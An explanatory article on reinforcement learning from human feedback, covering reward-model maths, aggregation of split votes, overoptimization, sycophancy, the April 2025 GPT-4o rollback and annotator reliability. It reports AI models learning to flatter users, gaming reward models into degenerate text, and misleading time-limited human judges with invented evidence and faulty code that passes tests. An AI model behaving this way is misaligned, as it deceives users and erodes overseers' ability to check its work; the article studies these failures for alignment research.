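# Learning values from feedback: the reliability of teachers and the aggregation of their preferences

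## How feedback becomes a reward and then behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. Both stages teach imitation, which is of little use where nobody can easily write the ideal answer. Saying which of two answers is better is often much easier. RLHF turns these judgements into a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that its answers earn more of it. The people who judge are the model's teachers, and other AI models can take their place.

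The recipe has become more complex since OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that developers used a single pipeline in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 were training many specialist models and merging them into one. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the result serves as the reward. AI models supply many of the comparisons, or grade answers against written rubrics (lists of criteria). Human comparisons remain for questions with no answer key, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder (Lambert, *Lecture 8*).

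They also serve to test finished models. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked them to choose one. Arena, a company that grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors vote between chatbots, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses. Outsiders can't easily tell how much human data the leading labs still train on. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

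### From one comparison to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 28-year-old snowboarder asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. Suppose a teacher reads two summaries of it, A and B. A mentions that he lives in San Jose, B leaves that out, and the teacher picks A. Some interfaces also ask how much better A is, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answer to one bit, which records only that A was chosen and B rejected.

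The next step is to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt (the Reddit post), r(x, A) is the score for response A, and the left-hand side is the chance that a teacher prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of −2 gives about 12%.

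Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. It does so by minimizing a loss:

L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the response the teacher picked, y⁻ is the one the teacher rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If A and B have equal scores, the teacher's choice of A adds 0.69 to the loss. It adds only 0.13 if A is already 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if A is 2 points behind. Training therefore raises A's score relative to B's, and it pushes hardest on comparisons where the current scores most favour the rejected response. Because the same network scores every response, this one choice also changes the scores of summaries nobody has compared.

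Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A high score therefore means only that a response is better than the alternatives, which may all be bad.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries with unusual care. Their teachers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On news articles, a kind of text the reward model had not trained on, its larger version matched the teachers' choices 66.5% of the time, and the teachers matched each other 66.9% of the time. The teachers' choices defined success, yet they disagreed on about one comparison in three, even on a task as modest as judging short summaries.

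### From the score to behaviour

The model that developers want to improve, the policy, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses a little more likely. The objective has two parts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy π produces. π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they have not moved. τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that the reward model never saw in training but happens to score highly.

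If the optimization succeeds completely, the result has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by an exponential in its score. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this equation for the score, giving r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the τ log Z(x) term cancels. This leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still assumes that each response has a single score and that the probability of a teacher choosing one response over another depends on the difference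 between their scores.

### What a split vote turns into

If five teachers compare A and B, a share p of them prefers A, and every vote goes into the training data, the loss for that pair is lowest when σ(gap) = p, which means the gap between the two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, if three of the five prefer A, and ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, if four do. Many developers instead take a majority vote first and train on the winner.

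| Votes for A and B | Best-fitting gap, all votes kept | Record after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.41 | A wins |
| 4–1 | 1.39 | A wins |
| 5–0 | no finite value | A wins |

For a unanimous pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, and only limited training and the influence of other comparisons stop the gap from growing. After a majority vote, a 3–2 split is recorded exactly like a 5–0 one, so training pushes its gap upward just as strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent systems flatten votes in this way and treat the discarded shares as noise.

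The damage shows up in experiments, though less uniformly than you would expect from the arithmetic. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on both kinds of label. Majority labels gave larger gaps and mostly worse-calibrated probabilities, but on one dataset they gave better accuracy on a standard benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%). The two reward models performed about equally well when the policy only picked the best of several responses. Under PPO, however, the policy trained against the majority-label reward model soon got worse.

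*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models were nearly as decisive on pairs that divided teachers as on pairs they agreed on, even when the training data included every teacher's answer. One large public reward model gave its higher-scoring response a probability of 84% where teachers agreed and 76% where most of them had called a tie. Training on all the votes may also make models worse on the easy cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied a different task, spotting sexist comments in Arabic, and reports that training on vote shares brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

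### Why small errors grow

A score gap of 0.41 can have a large effect on behaviour when τ is small. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by this much, the exponential formula with τ = 1 gives a policy that produces them 60% and 40% of the time, matching the teachers' split. With τ = 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy produces the response that three in five teachers preferred 98% of the time. The same formula applies to errors in the score, so overrating a response by 0.2 multiplies its odds relative to other responses by 1.2 at τ = 1 and by 7.4 at τ = 0.1.

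*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the idealized formula to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Under the formula, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average exponential weight than correcting ones. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if most score poorly. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify.

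The Reddit project shows the same effect with a milder preference. The teachers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the models converged on the longest length allowed. With much more optimization against the reward model, the policy stopped writing sensible summaries. One over-optimized summary of the gymnastics post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model scored such text highly, while people preferred it less and less.

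Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human teachers, so that the "true" score was always available. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against those. The true score rose, peaked and then fell. Selection explains part of this. If the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, picking the top scorer partly selects for noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. But selection of this kind would only slow improvement, not cause a decline, so there must be another cause too. The gymnastics summary suggests that, under enough optimization, the policy reaches text unlike anything the teachers compared. The KL penalty acted like early stopping in these experiments. It did not raise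 the true score reached at a given distance from the starting model, though this result may depend on the training settings.

More comparisons improve the policy, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy is allowed to move. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Moving the policy further than the data supports gains nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fits almost as well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Such noise averages out with enough data because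 it is independent from one label to the next, but a preference that most teachers share, such as the one for length, does not average out.

### Two readings of disagreement

A 3–2 split among five teachers has two possible explanations. There may be a right answer that some of them got wrong because they were tired, misread the post, or did not know enough. Their answers are then noisy measurements of the same thing. Alternatively, all five may have answered correctly about what they value, and they value different things.

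The two readings differ in what happens when more people answer. Suppose each teacher is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If instead 60% of people like detail and 40% like brevity, asking 101 of them gives a more precise estimate of that split, but the majority label still leaves out the minority's preference.

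The two readings of disagreement call for different remedies. If teachers are noisy, it makes sense to write clearer instructions, collect several answers per comparison, give more weight to reliable teachers and discard likely mistakes. If they hold different values, those steps can discount the answers of people who made no mistake. It is then better to keep the vote shares, predict a spread of scores instead of a single one, train separate reward models for groups or individuals, or openly choose and defend a rule for combining the answers. Pooled training already applies such a rule, since in the ideal case it ranks responses by a voting method called the Borda count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and it treats disagreement as a possible sign of ambiguity or plural values rather than measurement error alone.

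There is evidence for both readings. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) takes the noise reading and estimates that error rates in public preference datasets approach 50% in the worst case. Its estimates come from Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so a label that reflects an unusual preference can also count as an error. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which teachers disagreed by hand. Teachers disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and more than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of cases. These figures probably favour the values reading, because the selection left out pairs on which no teacher had more than a slight preference, where careless mistakes are most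 likely. It is also easy to find a plausible reason for a disagreement after the fact. Still, mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain the pattern.

Most datasets surely contain both mistakes and differences in taste. One comparison in PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, sets an answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president against one naming Cyril Ramaphosa. A teacher who preferred the first for its accuracy would be wrong, whereas a preference between two poems can't be wrong in that way. Both kinds of dispute reach the reward model as the same bit, and they can't be distinguished by vote share alone. Some of the teachers' choices may be neither mistakes nor expressions of taste, because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues, the teacher had no preference to report.

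OpenAI's researchers saw part of this problem in the summarization project, where they could treat their own judgement as the standard for a good summary. They wrote that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, and that developers should hire teachers from the groups the system will affect.

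## What a learner takes over from a single human teacher

A reward model learns to predict a teacher's choices, and its loss doesn't depend on the reasons for them. If a teacher tends to pick the longer summary, length becomes part of the score, whether the teacher likes detail or was skimming and took length as a sign of effort. Any feature of a response that helps predict the choice can affect the score.

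A learner takes over some of its teacher's tastes. A teacher who likes cautious prose teaches a model to hedge. A teacher may also find an answer that agrees with the user more pleasant than one that corrects them. Gaps in the teacher's knowledge matter too, since someone who checks programs with two easy tests will reward programs that pass them. And a teacher who thinks it wrong to eat meat may prefer whichever of two answers about farming says more about the animals.

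A reward model that predicts a teacher's choices more accurately still learns the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher can recognize the right answer in history but not in chemistry, where they pick whichever answer sounds more confident. A crude reward model would learn to reward both correctness and confidence a little in both subjects. A more accurate one would reward correctness in history and confidence in chemistry, because that best predicts this teacher's choices.

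Most of the difficulties arise even with a careful and honest human teacher. Others arise because teachers contradict themselves, a few deliberately give misleading answers, and AI teachers pass on their own traits.

### Values and errors can look the same

A learner can't separate a teacher's values from the teacher's mistakes by observing behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

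Take a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer corrects the user and the other agrees. A teacher picks the agreeing answer 73% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that it scores one point higher. Two quite different people would choose like this:

| What the teacher cares about | Value of the correction | Value of the agreeing answer | Bias when choosing | Picks agreement |
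|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, but agreement charms them | 1 | 0 | +2 for agreeing answers | 73% |
| Accuracy, and agreement even more | 1 | 2 | none | 73% |

Only the sum of value and bias affects the choice, so these two people would match on every other comparison as well. Yet the correction serves the charmed teacher better, and the agreeing answer serves the other one better. A teacher with every sign flipped would also match them. This teacher dislikes both accuracy and agreement, and tends to pick whichever answer they like less.

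Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. In the Sydney example, that would favour the explanation that the teacher prizes agreement, since it assumes no bias. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, the possibly flawed process that turns those values into actions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

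Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour must generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Adding a few lines to that program is enough to define someone who values exactly what they do and never errs, someone who values nothing and acts this way regardless, or someone who wants the opposite and always fails. These three absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. A realistic one has to contain much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a learner found the realistic explanation, a version with both the values and the planner reversed would be about as simple.

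The proof depends on a "reasonable" programming language and covers only the absurd explanations and the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the realistic explanation is longer, but conjecture it and give supporting examples. The conjecture seems hard to doubt, given how long people have argued about what counts as rational.

Breaking the tie requires an assumption about values or errors that cannot be inferred from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and note that people must share many of them, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Bradley–Terry training already assumes that a teacher's errors are random and become rarer as the gap in value between the options widens. Any consistent bias in the choices therefore counts as a value, so in the Sydney example training adopts the interpretation in which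 the teacher values agreement.

A developer could instead assume that agreeing with a false belief has no value in itself, and treat the two extra points as bias. The developer could also trust answers that people give with plenty of time and good tools over hurried ones, or explicitly model a known bias, such as impatience, and estimate it together with the person's preferences. Asking teachers what they value does not avoid the problem, because their answers can change with the order of the questions, and someone still has to decide which answer to believe.

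### Favourite words and learned caution

Readers noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that it overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback was the cause. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of a small Llama model, an open language model from Meta, and had each version write the rest. Only one version had been trained on human preferences. That version used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the other, and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than the other version did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

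The two versions also differ in other training, so Juzek and Ward imitated the feedback process as well. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for content and length, with many more of the favoured words in one abstract of each pair. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire people in the Global South to give feedback. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings went to the abstract with more of the favoured words.

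The 52.4% preference is slight, and it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The significance test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to twenty. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between texts, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Pairs in which the wordier version contained "nuanced" went the other way, at 46.6%, so these readers apparently did not like the word that increased most.

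Optimization could enlarge a small preference, but perhaps not enough to explain the habit. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the idealized formula would make the preferred version 2.6 times as likely as the other, far less than the 29-fold rise in a single word. Either training amplified the preference much more than the formula predicts, or something else contributed. Human feedback remains the most plausible source of the habit, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it the teachers caused.

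If feedback workers did cause the models to overuse certain words, it is still unclear why. Many of the words were already becoming more common, and feedback workers tend to be young, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's English. Alternatively, people who skim unfamiliar science may treat certain words as signs of quality. The habit has since spread back to people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, which found that words ChatGPT overproduces became abruptly more common after its release.

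A teacher's apparent taste may also come from whoever wrote the instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked their teachers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, their model, InstructGPT, answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly responsible for this answer.

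### Liking to hear that you are right

Sycophancy is the best-studied trait of this sort. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used a language model to label each pair with 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on those features alone correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

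Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response the teachers preferred, though not always the best. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the teachers also rewarded truthfulness. Even so, the teachers' preference for agreement became the standard explanation for why chatbots flatter users.

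Newer measurements suggest that explanation is too simple. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used an automatic grader to judge whether the user's claim had merit and how far each answer endorsed it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries that Meta's researchers designed to capture diverse values. The two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim had merit.

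These results are more compatible than they seem. An effect can be small and still be among the best predictors if all the other effects are small too. A learner can also pick up a bad habit without seeing bad examples. If users are right in most of the training conversations, teachers will rightly prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general.

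Feedback is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in a Claude model before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, increased during that training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence of sycophancy in models with no feedback training, but also an attempt that failed to reproduce this finding on OpenAI's models.

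One remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops feedback training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty targets prompts in which the user is wrong, and a developer needs information from outside the comparisons to recognize them, as you would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

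On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then published two explanations.

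OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings-based reward.

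OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several of them were thinking of its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

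The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it checked the teachers' judgement by asking the same kind of teacher again. Such tests at OpenAI measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would do well on them.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results are good, and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. These changes mostly add evidence from people who are not enjoying the flattery at that moment, but someone at OpenAI must still decide how much agreement is too much.

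### When the teacher cannot check

People can prefer a false answer simply because they can't tell that it is false, even if they don't like flattery. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each. One agreed persuasively with the mistake, and the other corrected it and explained why. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45% of the time on the hardest ones. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. The test was deliberately severe, since the researchers had picked each false reply from 4,096 attempts because a similar reward model scored it highly.

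Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model trains against judges like these. In one task the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

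Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, yet they often passed every test the students wrote.

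Later work has cast doubt on how much of this came from ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model, and gave the reward models none of the passage. In about 87% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues then gave the full text to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer earned more reward by getting worse.

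They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people, so the size of the original effect is uncertain and the programming result has yet to be properly tested. Their repair also let the new reward model see the evidence, which removed the condition that made the experiment interesting. Together, the two papers suggest that a model learns to be right when its reward depends on being right, but learns mainly to be persuasive when neither it nor its judge can see the facts. A teacher who must judge a 5,000-token passage in three minutes falls between these two cases.

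### One answer, a small team or a single user

How much of one person's outlook reaches the model also depends on how developers collect judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and, to save money, had most comparisons judged by only one of them. A single judgment doesn't show whether other people would have disagreed. But over thousands of comparisons, one contractor's quirks mostly average out unless others share them.

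Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the result depended on particular people. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth, leaving out a different group each time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors they had not learned from, compared with 72.4% for those they had. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Most of what the reward models learned was evidently shared by the contractors.

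That is reassuring about individual quirks but not about shared ones. The contractors came through the same two companies, passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Even a random team of 40 would, about two times in three, include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to these contractors, to the researchers who wrote the instructions and to the customers who supplied the prompts, not to human values in general.

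Groups of teachers can differ sharply on moral questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made an unjustified moral claim or misjudged a personal conflict, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF favoured it by 3.4 points, while the participants in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. The conversations and instructions also differed, so differences between the people can't account for the whole gap. Still, a developer who picked one of these datasets would also be choosing how much to favour agreeing with users who are in the wrong.

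Personalization narrows the source of feedback further, to the user alone. This suits matters of taste, where nobody else's preference is relevant, but it also removes other people's judgements, which might have offset the user's mistakes. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI proposed more personalization as part of the solution, arguing that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. In its second, OpenAI said that memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

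Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found one in a controlled test. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement, each aimed at a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, even though the models only read the profile and were not trained on it. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised inappropriate agreement, whereas a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from personal talk in general rather than from knowing the user's views.

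## Checking whether a teacher's answers express a stable preference

If five teachers split 3–2, a developer can't tell from the split alone whether the two in the minority made mistakes or wanted something different. Before deciding how much weight to give each teacher, the developer can measure how often different teachers agree and how often a single teacher gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

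### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters teachers, because some of it would happen anyway. Suppose two teachers judge the same 200 comparisons. Both pick A in 75 of them, both pick B in another 75, and they differ on the remaining 50, so they agree 75% of the time. But each picks A half the time, and two people tossing coins would agree on half the comparisons. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two teachers, measures how far they get from chance towards perfect agreement:

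κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each teacher uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would correspond to a kappa of about 0.46 if they picked each of the two options equally often.

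Teachers agree by chance more often when one answer is much more common. Two teachers who each label 80% of prompts safe would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 75% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.22. A low kappa can therefore reflect an uneven split between answers as well as careless teachers.

Weighted versions of kappa penalize a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" more than a smaller disagreement. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the two preference datasets they studied. For more than two teachers, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also handles rating scales and missing answers.

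### Agreeing with yourself

Teachers can give consistent answers individually and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Yet when the same people later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. A one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences between people rather than from inconsistency in each person's ratings.

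Teachers' agreement with their own earlier answers also gives a baseline for how often they should agree with each other. If a teacher picks A 75% of the time and their answers are independent, they repeat their own choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Two teachers who both pick A 75% of the time would also agree 62.5% of the time, even though their preferences are the same. But if each teacher repeated 90% of their own choices and the two agreed on only 70%, their preferences would differ.

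Weak leanings of this kind seem to be common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers three days later. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". The usual one-bit record of which answer a person chose doesn't distinguish between the two.

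### Four kinds of answer

Some answers may not express even a weak preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for this before debating how to combine answers. They borrow the idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who were asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

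A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever stands out, which is why more people choose a treatment when it is described as having 90% survival than when it is described as having 10% mortality. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a misread task. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, although it may still be only partly formed. Ghafouri and colleagues place these types on a scale from no signal to strong signal.

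Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) deliberately gave its participants no guidelines on what makes a good response. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

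Both rates probably overstate the instability. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, so in the others the teacher may have had a good reason to change the score. In a wider pool of PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical, as you would expect if the scores differed mainly because the responses did.

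The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues read each one and assigned it to a type:

| Type | Example | One teacher's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
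| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | An answer that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen teachers |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

It's hard to imagine three different opinions of that greeting. The scale could be part of the cause, since PRISM included no guidance on what score an adequate greeting deserves. The same teacher might prefer the greeting to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences.

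The split between types is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide which cases were non-attitudes. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Because they examined only inconsistent answers, they can't estimate how many consistent answers were also non-attitudes.

### The same request in different words

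Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases for these three pairs, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24.2% for two prompts about a reactor, 22.2% for two questions about finding flaws in an app, and 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One person gave 100 to the reactor prompt that asked for steps to override boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to the one that asked for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

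In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One person gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a much more graphic version.

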